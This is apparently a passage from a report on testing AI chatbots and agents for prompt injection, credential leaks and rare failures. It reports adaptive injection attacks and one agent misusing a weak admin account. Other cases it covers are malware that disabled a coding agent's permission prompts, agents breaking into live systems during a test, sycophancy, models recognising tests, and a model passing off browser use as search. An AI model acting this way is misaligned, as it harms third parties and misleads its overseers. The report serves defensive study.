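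These transfer rates are somewhat uncertain. Participants could take an attack that worked on one model and try it on the next, so some of the collected attacks may already have been reused across models before the rerun. The team also reran each attack only once per model, and many failed even against the model they had originally worked on.

The one-way pattern is also a problem for tests that reuse old attacks. Most of the 2,679 attacks came from weaker models, so a strong model can resist nearly all of them and still be vulnerable to a new one. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) illustrates this with the company's own model, Beam. In two tests that used the same planted message for every model, the attacks succeeded against Beam 3.1% and 3.6% of the time. Gray Swan then tested Beam with an adaptive automated attacker allowed up to 200 attempts per scenario. Individual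 attempts at prompt injection rarely worked, but the attacker succeeded at least once in most scenarios.

Reflection AI also measured how many tasks the agents completed. On one of its fixed tests, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra had an attack success rate of 4.6%, close to Beam's. But even without an attack, Nemotron completed only 21.7% of the tasks, compared with 83.3% for Beam. Part of Nemotron's apparent safety came from completing so few tasks, as with Opus in the inbox.

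A short instruction to treat anything a tool returns as data, not as orders, reduced Beam's attack success rates to 0.3% and 0%. On one of the tests, it cut the rate for another model, Inkling 1T, from 43.4% to 1.1% without reducing task completion. The warnings Google added to its system prompt are the same kind of remedy. These results are encouraging, but the tests used a single fixed message that was not designed to get around the instruction.

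### Later rounds and the bounty on production harnesses

Gray Swan repeated the indirect injection competition several times in 2026, including in April, June, July and August. The scenarios cover irreversible harm, such as sending private data to an outsider, destroying data or making unintended payments. Reflection AI includes a chart of the results but draws no conclusion about credentials from it.

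A smaller Gray Swan test of Beam, which offered agents ways to complete a task by breaking a stated limit, did cover credentials. In five runs, Beam never sent credentials to a site with a misspelled address, and in another five it never obeyed an instruction in a web document to send out a secret. These results are good, but five runs are too few to establish a low leak rate. An agent that leaked 45% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of showing no leaks in five runs. In the same test, when a weakly protected administrator account was available, Beam took a shortcut that harmed third parties in three of five runs. So an agent that resists credential theft may still misuse credentials.

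Reflection AI also describes a three-week public bounty for indirect prompt injection against production harnesses, the software that companies ship. It is sponsoring the bounty with other AI developers and calls it the largest and most realistic red-teaming challenge so far. The contest was still under way when the report came out. Its results should be more informative about deployed agents, because in the competition Dziemian and colleagues describe, the organisers asked model providers to switch off their filters. Production harnesses may also require approval, restrict tools or keep credentials out of reach. The earlier competitions could not measure how often an attack gets past all these protections together.

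### How paid attackers differ from criminals

In the competition reported in 2026, the attacker could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action to cause. A criminal who sends a malicious email usually doesn't know what else is in the inbox or which tools the agent has. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper limit on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn.

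A criminal has other advantages, however. The competition gave each attacker one place to plant text and the agent one turn to respond. Someone attacking a real company could try several routes over weeks and adjust each message to the agent's last reply. Prizes in the 2025 competition rewarded the number of successes, speed and being first to break a model, so participants had reason to try many models and scenarios. A criminal may need only one attack that works on one popular product, and would want to keep it secret.

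The success rates also depend on who took part. In the later competition, the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, and the attempts included beginners' experiments and early drafts. Opus's rate of 0.5% is therefore not the chance that a malicious email will succeed, and an attacker may be able to try more than once. The rates are more useful for comparing models, because most models faced a similar number of participants and their ranking stayed largely stable as attempts accumulated.

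### Leaks that never reach the final answer

Some products divide a task among several agents, and a password can pass between them without appearing in the answer. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that returned a harmless appointment confirmation but, while preparing it, sent the patient's complete medical record to another agent that was only verifying something.

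El Yagoubi and colleagues built 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and business. Half of them included an attack. A typical scenario gave the agents 29 sensitive pieces of information, and the task required three of them. The team planted unique markers, realistic fake numbers and facts written in ordinary prose, then searched the final answers, the messages between agents and the agents' shared memory for anything the task didn't need.

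When several agents worked together, 68.9% of runs leaked unnecessary sensitive information in the final answer, the messages between agents, or shared memory. Messages contained such information in 68.8% of runs and shared memory in 46.7%. Final answers contained it in 27.2% of runs, compared with 43.2% for a single agent, so checking only final answers would make the multi-agent system look safer.

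The paper states that inspecting only final answers misses 41.7% of violations, but that figure is a share of all runs. Something leaked in 68.9% of runs, and the leak was visible in the final answer in 27.2%. A reviewer who read only the final answers would therefore have missed about 61% of the runs with a leak.

Whether a message between agents in the same product counts as a leak depends on the standard. El Yagoubi and colleagues apply data minimisation, the principle that each part of a system should receive only what it needs. An internal message doesn't give a credential to a thief, but it creates another copy, which may end up in a log or reach an agent with weaker restrictions. Under the definition of credential leakage used here, sending a password to an agent that doesn't need it is a leak, though a less serious one than typing it into a phishing page.

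The rates shouldn't be applied to credentials, because the scenarios mostly involved personal and business records and the models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. An LLM judge found 82% of the leaks, many of them paraphrases that a search for exact text would have missed. Unlike a diagnosis, a password is useless once paraphrased, so a test for credentials could search the internal messages for exact values and rely less on a judge, which can make mistakes. The harness already handles those messages, so the main extra work is recording them, but the record will then hold another copy of every credential it catches.

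## Finding and revoking leaked credentials

Testers know which fake passwords to search for because they planted them. A company looking for real leaks often has no complete list of its own credentials, so its software has to recognise them by how they look or how someone uses them. The company then has to revoke the leaked credential, which can take far longer than finding it.

### How a secret scanner recognises a key

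A secret scanner usually combines three checks. The first compares text with known formats. Many services start all their keys with the same few characters, so a rule can search for those characters followed by the right number of letters and digits.

The second check measures randomness, to find keys that have no standard prefix. A common measure is Shannon entropy, in bits per character:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

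Here $p_i$ is the share of the string made up of character $i$. A string that repeats one character scores 0. A string of $n$ different characters scores $\log_2 n$, the highest possible score for that length. These invented examples use a threshold of 3.5 bits:

| Text in a file | Known format | Randomness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `acme_live_7Qm2xV9tKp4LzR8wB3nYc6HdJ5sGf1Ta`, a key from a service that starts all its keys with `acme_live_` | Yes | 5.00 after the prefix | Caught |
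| `9f3a1c7e5b0d2846e81b6d4029c7fa53`, the checksum of a file | No | 4.00 | False alarm |
| `harbour7`, a password in the command `connect --user admin --pass harbour7` | No | 2.75 | Missed |
| `computer`, an ordinary word | No | 3.00 | Correctly ignored |

The password scores lower than the ordinary word "computer", so a threshold low enough to catch it would flag both. An eight-character password can't score above $\log_2 8 = 3$, however random it is, so this scanner would miss every password of that length.

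A scanner can also use the surrounding words, for example by flagging whatever follows `--pass`. But programs accept passwords in many ways, and their manuals are full of placeholders that look like passwords. According to Cybernews, Apiiro found that two popular scanners, Gitleaks and TruffleHog, mostly miss passwords typed in commands. They are therefore poorly suited to checking the commands that Claude Code saves.

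The third check is whether the key works. The scanner sends the issuer a harmless request with the key and records whether the issuer accepts it. This separates working keys from expired keys and example keys. However, a failed check doesn't prove that a credential is invalid. For example, a scanner on the internet can't test the password of a database that only accepts connections from inside a company's network.

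GitHub's own scanner covers a repository's whole history, all its branches, and its comments and discussions, according to Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026). Public repositories get it automatically and free, while private ones may need a particular plan. Organisations can add patterns for their own key formats.

Pattern matching works less well outside code. Microsoft, which sells security software, gives as examples a storage key split across several emails and a credential in a terminal screenshot. A text search would not find a key in an image like the ones agents published in the PixelLeak cases.

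### Blocking at commit

A company can run the scanner before a commit enters the project's history, or when someone uploads the commit. If the scanner recognises a key, it blocks the commit or upload, so the key never becomes public. But it uses the same rules as any other scanner, so it would still miss `harbour7`.

The check also has to run in the right place. If an agent on an employee's laptop copies a work password into a project and uploads the project to the employee's personal GitHub account, a check on the company's own repositories won't catch it. A check on the laptop could stop the upload, but only if one had been installed.

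Around 6 million developers have exposed secrets through personal accounts, according to *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, a Help Net Security article written from GitGuardian's point of view. GitGuardian has sent these developers nearly 12 million warning emails. The company sells monitoring for this problem, and it doesn't say what share of the secrets belonged to an employer.

### Logs of agent sessions

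Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex leave a log of prompts on the machine where they run. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, has collected and studied many of these logs to learn how attackers use AI. A company can use its own logs to see which files an agent opened and which commands it ran. In the NordLayer case, an agent exposed the same passwords in 10 sessions, and a review of the first session could have prevented the nine later exposures.

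But a security team can't use logs on an employee's laptop unless it collects them, and someone has to turn logging on first. eSecurity Planet's *AI-Driven Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges in Under 10 Minutes* describes an attacker who took over an AWS account and used it to run several AI models at the victim's expense. The account's logging of model requests was off, so it did not record what the attacker asked the models to do.

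### Limits on outgoing traffic

A company can also restrict which outside addresses its machines may contact, and record the attempts. Two thefts show when this works.

In November 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents. According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026), the added code ran whenever Python started, even if nobody used the toolkit. It collected keys and passwords and sent them to an outside website in a single request. Limiting a machine to approved addresses would probably have blocked that request, since few companies would have had a reason to approve the site.

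The second theft, in August 2025, used malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. According to Docker, the malware looked for an installed coding agent, turned off its permission prompts and had it list files likely to contain secrets. The malware then uploaded the contents of those files to a public repository under the victim's own GitHub account. A developer's list of approved addresses nearly always includes GitHub, so it would not have blocked this upload. Guan's attack on Copilot got past GitHub's firewall in the same way, because the firewall allowed traffic to GitHub.

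Docker sells a sandbox that blocks all connections by default and logs each one it allows or denies. Such a log could have recorded the upload in the Nx theft, but as one of the machine's many connections to GitHub. The log would help an investigator afterwards, but someone watching for theft could easily overlook the upload.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a fake key that opens nothing and raises an alarm when someone tries it. The company doesn't have to recognise the theft or guess which route the thief will take. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use the key, so false alarms should be rare, unlike in the monitoring of conversations for suicide risk. (The company's own scanner could still set off the alarm by checking whether the key is live.)

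The decoy can't detect every leak. A thief who takes only the real key raises no alarm, and an accidental leak goes unnoticed until someone finds the decoy and tries it.

Attackers also check for decoys. ai.rud.is (2026) describes an attacker who ran one script from six addresses over six days, asking web servers for files in which AI tools keep their keys. Each run also requested a file with a made-up name, apparently because a server that responds as if it has such a file is probably a decoy. The precaution didn't fully work, because the attacker still took a credential and tried it on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models.

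### How decoy servers exposed a campaign

Whole servers can also be decoys, and Amazon runs a worldwide network of them called MadPot. On Amazon's security blog, Moses reports that from 3 October to 5 November 2026, AI agents included their own operating memory in requests to MadPot. The agents ran on ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, normally with the owner's permission. In ARTEX, the operator sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps.

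Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes how the agents searched for AI applications exposed to the internet, extracted the API keys, checked that the keys worked and added them to a shared pool. The agents then used the pooled keys to pay for the model requests they needed to find more keys.

Some of Amazon's decoys imitated services that give access to language models, and the thieves' agents apparently mistook them for real ones. Each request to a model includes the agent's earlier rounds, so the agents sent Amazon a record of their instructions and results. Thieves who had paid for a model, or run one on their own computers, would not have revealed this record to Amazon.

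The records listed hundreds of targets. The operators had told the agents to work through countries in a fixed order, to prefer companies' live sites to personal projects, and to grade each stolen key by whether it worked and what it gave access to. Amazon warned customers who might be affected. It could not independently verify every outcome in the records, according to Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms*, and some of the targets may never have lost anything.

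The length of the campaign is also uncertain. Cybernews reports that it began on 3 October and that Amazon disrupted it on 5 November. Moses gives these dates only for the captured requests, and Columbus Post extends the period to mid-November. The agents could have started earlier and continued later.

Amazon has since reported another case from MadPot, in which an agent attempted an intrusion almost unaided in 12.7 minutes. Boero (2026), in *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS*, adds that MadPot recorded a rise of about 800% in attempted attacks on AI systems over six months. That figure depends partly on how many decoys Amazon runs and what they imitate, so it may not reflect the growth of attacks elsewhere.

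### Deleted keys that still work

Even if a developer deletes a key from a public repository within an hour of one of these detectors finding it, the key still works. It also remains in the project's history and in any copies.

GitGuardian tested whether an agent would find such keys by planting nine credentials in the configuration files, old commits and side branches of a simulated GitHub repository. Its researchers ran a version of ARTEX with no secret scanner on the repository. Some prompts told the agent to look for secrets, while others only asked it to assess the repository's security.

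Help Net Security reports that the agent found eight of the nine credentials in every run in which it investigated. It began searching within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt had not mentioned credentials. With everyday developer commands, it recovered an AWS key that had been removed from the files one commit after it was added.

GitGuardian did not publish the number of runs, and its result excludes any in which the agent did not investigate. One small repository seeded with keys is also much easier to search than the whole of GitHub. The model declined to use the credentials it found, so the test covers only discovery. GitGuardian has a commercial interest in the result, but anyone who knows Git would expect the agent to recover the deleted key.

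The test did not measure one advantage the agent may have over a scanner. A language model can read the command that contains `harbour7` and work out that the word is a password. A company could use an agent to search its own repositories, but the agent would send every password it found to the model's provider.

Many owners never cancel a leaked key. GitGuardian retested secrets that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% of them still worked in January 2026. If owners had cancelled them at a steady rate since the middle of 2022, they would have cancelled about 12% of the remaining keys each year, and it would take more than five years to cancel half of them. Some of these keys may open nothing of value, which would give their owners little reason to cancel them. The 64% figure doesn't separate those keys from keys to production databases.

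### Five minutes from search to theft

In a case that Microsoft disclosed in November 2026, an attacker's agent searched public GitHub and found a client secret, a password that a program uses to identify itself to another service. The agent used the secret to sign in to Microsoft's cloud as that program. Five minutes after starting the search, it was taking data from Azure Key Vault, where companies store passwords and keys.

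A batch of the agent's requests to the vault failed because they used the wrong API version. About 28 seconds later, the agent succeeded with the right one. Help Net Security reports that no human helped. According to Infobae, Microsoft is more cautious and presents such sequences as signs of adaptive problem-solving.

The five-minute figure comes from one case and is not an average. Reports also differ about which tool was used. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers using ARTEX to search GitHub for this type of secret, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* notes that Microsoft attributes the five-minute case to agentic software in general.

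It matters more that the five minutes are counted from the start of the agent's search rather than from when the secret became public, because the owner might have had months to cancel it. The two minutes before someone used Ben Ari's fake AWS keys are a better guide to how little time an owner might have. In either case, an owner who waits for signs of abuse before cancelling a key will probably be too late.

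### Watching for stolen keys in use

Abuse of a stolen key can be hard to detect because the key produces a valid sign-in. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* describes a group whose ARTEX agents tried to guess passwords for 327 accounts and failed more than 151,000 times, without a single success. The agents also used four of their stolen credentials for ConnectWise cloud applications to sign in more than 200 times in under four minutes. An alarm that counts failed logins would have reported the guessing but missed these successful sign-ins.

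The speed of the successful sign-ins was unusual. ARTEX does not hide its activity by default, and its bursts of requests and rapid retries stand out in logs, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has concluded that such tools "trade stealth for speed", but warns that future ones may be built for stealth. An agent that waited an hour between requests would be much harder to distinguish from the program whose key it had stolen, but the slower pace would give the owner more time to find the leak by other means.

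### Revocation, rotation and expiry

Revocation means the issuer stops accepting a credential, which makes every copy useless at once. Rotation means replacing a credential with a new one. To avoid an interruption, the owner creates the new credential, gives it to each program that used the old one, checks that the programs all work, and then revokes the old one. After a public leak, the owner may have to revoke the old credential first and accept that some programs will stop working.

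Automatic expiry removes the need for someone to notice the leak. Doppler, which sells software for managing secrets, describes its version in *Dynamic Secrets Azure Service Principal*. When a program requests access for a limited time, Doppler creates a new client secret for it and revokes the secret when the time is up. As with other short-lived credentials, an agent that needs only five minutes could still use the secret before it expires.

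Organisations delay revocation mainly because they fear breaking something. A website, a nightly backup and a former employee's script may all use the same password. If nobody has a list of these uses, the only way to find them may be to revoke the password and see what fails. Whoever revokes it will get the blame for any outage, whereas a theft may never happen, or may happen when someone else is responsible.

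Replacing credentials can take a lot of work, even in a well-documented system. Microsoft's *Rotating credentials in Azure API Management* (2026), a guide for a single cloud service, covers at least five kinds of credential, including subscription keys and connection strings. It advises administrators to test every command outside their live systems first. This is sensible for a planned rotation, but a company doing it for the first time after a leak may need days. Many companies also handle such changes through a queue of requests and a weekly slot for updates.

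Long delays are normal, at least among GitGuardian's customers. Help Net Security reports that in GitGuardian's data on breaches of company policy, 60% of violations involved credentials that had stayed valid for too long and 17% involved secrets leaked inside the company.

An issuer could shorten the delay by revoking a key automatically when a scanner finds it in public and confirms that it works. This would cause some outages, but someone may try the exposed key within minutes. Fewer people could have taken a key found in an internal document, so an orderly rotation within a day or so seems better in that case.

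### Access that survives revocation

Cancelling the leaked key may not remove an intruder who has already used it. The security firm Huntress saw an application involved in the ConnectWise attack give itself the top administrator role in one organisation's account. The intruders also added new secrets set to expire in 2028. Revoking the original credential would have left those secrets working, so the organisation also had to search for keys, accounts and permissions created while the intruders had access.

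Temporary tokens can also outlast the credential that produced them. The agent-framework malware copied stored keys and tried to request new tokens from cloud services, using the identity of the machine it was running on. The security firm StepSecurity, which analysed the malware, found no confirmation that it obtained any, but warned that rotating stored secrets does not cancel tokens already issued.

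This also limits managed identities, one of Microsoft's main recommendations. With these, the cloud platform confirms a program's identity and issues it tokens, so developers have no key to store or leak on GitHub. But malware on the same machine may be able to request a token just as the program does. Eric Paulsen of Coder, which sells development environments, told Help Net Security that a build system able to request new tokens "is itself a credential". He recommends deleting such machines after each job so that malware on them can't keep requesting tokens.

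## What tests before release miss

Tests catch many failures before release, but they miss others because they are much smaller than real use and usually simpler. If they caught more, companies would have fewer leaks to trace and fewer conversations to monitor.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful reply in a share $p$ of conversations. If testers run $n$ independent conversations, the chance that they see no harmful reply is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound, which the audit of Ash also used, is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

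$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A clean test of 3,000 conversations is therefore compatible with one failure in every 1,000, or 1,000 failures in a million conversations:

| Conversations tested, all clean | Highest failure rate still compatible | Failures per million conversations at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
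| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and calculates how strongly a test with no failures supports a claim of improvement. Suppose testers want to know whether a developer has halved a failure rate of 1%. Getting no failures on 520 prompts, the size of a public test called AdvBench, is about 14 times as likely if the rate is 0.5% as if it is still 1%, so it is strong evidence that the rate has fallen. But if the original rate was 0.1%, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely after a halving, so it provides almost no evidence.

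Kaur, who works at a security firm, argues that a test that better distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones can provide more evidence than a larger test. Suppose a red team would get harmful output from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from a safe one 10% of the time. One failed attempt would then be as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts in the 0.1% example. These rates are invented, and measuring real ones would require models already known to be safe or unsafe.

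The bound also assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of the ones users will have, which they rarely are. *Beyond Simulations* tested each model on McBain and colleagues' 30 questions about suicide, repeating each question 100 times. This produced 3,000 replies per model, but failures can cluster in a single question. Among the six questions clinicians had rated most dangerous, GPT-5.1 answered one directly 81% of the time and the other five almost never. Without that one question, the testers would have seen almost no failures in this group, however often they repeated the rest.

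Tests that ask each question only once can miss failures that appear when the question is repeated. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), the estimated failure rate was near zero after a few repeats of each prompt and settled only after a moderate number. About 5.5% of replies failed even at the setting that makes a model's word choice least random.

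The predicted number of incidents also depends on how failure is defined. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates it by multiplying the failure rate by the expected number of queries. Google's Gemma model failed to refuse 14.14% of the time. Failing to refuse counts as a failure under two of the paper's three definitions, but the strictest counts only harmful replies.

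Tests of agents tend to be even smaller, because a single run can involve hundreds of calls to the model. The approximation $3/n$ is too rough for a test as small as Reflection AI's five runs with Beam, which requires the exact formula.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes a way to learn more from a small test. The method gives each query a graded measure of risk instead of a pass or fail, then projects how the measured risk will grow as the number of queries rises. The projection still requires test queries that resemble real ones.

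### Repeated attempts

Repetition can make even a very rare failure likely. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, 0.5% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. At that rate, the chance of at least one success, $1-(1-p)^n$, is about 39% after 100 independent attempts and 92% after 500.

Real attempts affect one another or share a cause, which can raise or lower the chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose one wording in 200 always works and the rest never do. The average success rate is again 0.5%, but someone who picks one wording at random and sends it 100 times has only a 0.5% chance of success. Someone who tries 100 different wordings again has about a 39% chance, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better.

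A person in distress can have the same effect without intending an attack, by rephrasing a question the chatbot refused. In a long conversation, the model's earlier replies can raise the risk further.

Attacks on agents often take several steps, and testers may check each step separately. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what such a test can establish. In one example, a harmful task has four steps, and testers start the agent at each step ten times. It fails every time. The testers want 97.5% confidence that the agent will complete the whole task no more than 1% of the time.

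This record is good enough for 169 attempts at individual steps if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps the steps it has completed. An agent that saves files or notes as it works may be closer to the second case.

A shared cause matters more when an agent must complete several steps than when it needs only one. Suppose each of two steps has a 10% chance of success, and the agent keeps its progress between attempts. If the chances are independent, it completes both steps in two attempts 1% of the time. But if one hidden condition, such as a faulty setting, decides whether both succeed, it completes them 10% of the time. Testers who checked each step separately would measure 10% either way, so they couldn't tell the two cases apart.

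### A model's score and the product people use

Saltz and Leibowicz divide a chatbot into a model layer, a product layer and a policy layer, which includes decisions such as when to escalate a conversation. Testing the model covers only the model layer. The product may be safer than its model, because a filter can catch a bad reply, or it may be more dangerous.

OpenAI has seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made its excessive agreement worse, although the company has no evidence that memory has this effect broadly. Testers who start every conversation from an empty account would miss those cases.

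Researchers can also mistake a test of the model for a test of the product. To match typical use, *Beyond Simulations* tested the GPT-5 models through the API without a system prompt. But ChatGPT users get OpenAI's system prompt and filters, so the match is doubtful.

An agent has more parts outside the model, such as the harness that saved passwords along with approved commands in Claude Code.

Few developers publish safety tests of the whole agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. It found agent-specific system cards, in which developers report a system's tests and risks, for only four: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (One of the paper's case studies counts only two.) It found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about third-party testing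 for 23. It found published capability scores for nine.

These figures describe what developers disclosed. "None found" in the index means the researchers found nothing public, so a developer may have tested an agent and kept the results private. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% responded, and only four of the 30 offered substantive comments. Some developers have probably published more since.

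Tests before release miss problems partly because no single company controls the whole agent. Nearly all the agents in the index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and most of their developers did not make the model. HubSpot, for example, sells Breeze, which businesses use to set up their own agents on OpenAI's models. HubSpot can't foresee all the ways businesses will use Breeze, and the businesses have no way to inspect the model. Staufer and colleagues conclude that tests should cover the tools an agent actually uses. For a system like Breeze, someone would have to test each customer's setup, and it is unclear from the index who should pay for that.

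### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI had tested many of them separately, and each had looked beneficial. One change added a reward to the model's training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited the model's tendency to agree too much with users.

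The update then went through four kinds of check:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on fixed sets of prompts | Maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Conversations with in-house experts | How the model feels to use | Some found it slightly "off" |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | Passed |
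| A/B test, which gives some users the new version | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy directly, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. OpenAI had good numbers but uneasy experts, and it released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor safeguard against this fault because it counted high user ratings as a sign of quality, and training had already rewarded the model for replies that users rated highly. If people tend to prefer agreement, a more agreeable model will do well in both training and the test. The safety tests had a different gap, since a model can encourage a harmful impulse without giving any forbidden information.

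By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from users' feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It committed to blocking a release over problems with the model's behaviour, such as deception or personality, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some releases early, and promised to announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

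Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from those the company intended. OpenAI had written a rule against sycophancy but had no test for it, and a test for sycophancy won't catch other faults that nobody has thought to measure. The model's sycophancy also predated the update, since the version of GPT-4o that accepted Lee's delusions in the experiment by Nicholls and colleagues dated from 2024.

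A test result can also go out of date even if the test was sound. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so results for "GPT-4o" may describe different models. The way people use a model can change too. OpenAI said people had begun to seek deeply personal advice from ChatGPT much more than they had a year earlier.

A business could test an agent on one model and later run it on another. Nine of the 30 agents in the index let customers choose among models from different companies, and Breeze picks one of OpenAI's models automatically.

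### Realistic tests and live systems

Models can often recognise a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of conversations and agent runs and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It classified at least 98.9% of the records in every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called `solution.py` were obvious clues. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would with a real user, although recognition alone doesn't prove that it does.

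Giving an agent real tools makes a test more realistic but also lets the agent do real damage. In August 2026, the evaluation nonprofit METR reported that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July had broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI avoid live systems by having a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When another model compared simulated sessions with real ones, it at first mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to chance, after the team gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

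### Replaying real conversations

The same team tests new chatbot models on real conversations. They take a ChatGPT conversation, remove the last reply and have the new model write another. A second model then checks that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, OpenAI can run the same checks on real traffic to see whether the tests correctly predicted the model's behaviour.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports results from about 1.3 million conversations. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000 replies, the forecast might be 15 or about 7. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed substantially between models, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual test with difficult prompts.

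The full paper reports weaker results. For GPT-5.4, replay was no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Replay also underestimated one kind of misbehaviour, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the replay software and the real product, which they expect they can fix.

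Replay also can't measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. If ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users each sent ten messages a week, a failure at that rate would happen 45,000 times a week. OpenAI therefore treats replay as a supplement to red-teaming.

The test also can't show where a whole conversation with the new model would lead, which matters for people in distress. The new model writes only one reply, after a history that an older model helped to write. OpenAI found no meaningful benefit from simulating more turns in early experiments, but those experiments measured average rates across many kinds of misbehaviour. Simulating more turns might still help to detect risk that builds up over a conversation.

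Once a developer has built the software, each new test takes mainly computing time. The loss of privacy is harder to reduce. OpenAI removes identifying details automatically and uses only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It also leaves out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. People who discuss suicide may be especially likely to choose a temporary chat or refuse to share their data, in which case replay would miss the conversations most relevant to self-harm advice.

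### Staged release and bounties

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small share of users first. If a product has 500 million weekly users, 1% of them is 5 million people. A failure that affects one in 100,000 of those people would affect about 50, which is enough to notice if someone is looking for it.

The GPT-4o update shows the weakness of staged release. OpenAI tried the update on a small group first, but it measured whether people liked the model and did not recognise the problem until two days after the full release. A staged release costs less than withdrawing a product, but it delays improvements and exposes the first users to any harm. Volunteers for an early phase may also be more technically confident and less vulnerable than the average user.

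A company could also give an agent its permissions in stages, starting with read-only tools. That would limit the damage from a failure, but the company would learn little about how the agent behaves once it can send email.

A bounty can stay open as long as the product is on sale, so outsiders can examine the current version with its real harness and settings. Staufer and colleagues found that 18 of the 30 agents had a bounty or another programme for reporting vulnerabilities, making this the most common remedy in the index. They did not measure what the programmes found.

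The best evidence that bounties work comes from individual reports, such as Guan's attacks on three agents in GitHub workflows. The companies paid him less than $2,000 in all. However, a bounty can't give a failure rate, because nobody counts the attempts that found nothing. Bounty rules also exclude many of the failures described here, including most harmful advice and, in OpenAI's safety bounty, injections that work less than half the time. Bounties therefore protect chatbots much less than agents.

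### Access for outside researchers

Outside researchers have less reason than developers to want a good result, but they can't see most of the evidence. OpenAI says on its alignment blog that developers usually can't share real conversations with academics or safety organisations because the conversations are private. Saltz and Leibowicz add that legal and competitive concerns limit what companies share even with one another.

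The privacy objection is strong for transcripts, because details of a person's life can identify them even after their name is removed. It is much weaker for other kinds of access, such as the anonymised patterns that Transluce received or test accounts with memory and filters switched on.

Testers can also use public conversations in place of private ones. Williams and colleagues repeated their replay test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from people who agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. Using WildChat, they also identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. An outsider could use this method for a rough check, but WildChat is old and doesn't include agents' work with tools.

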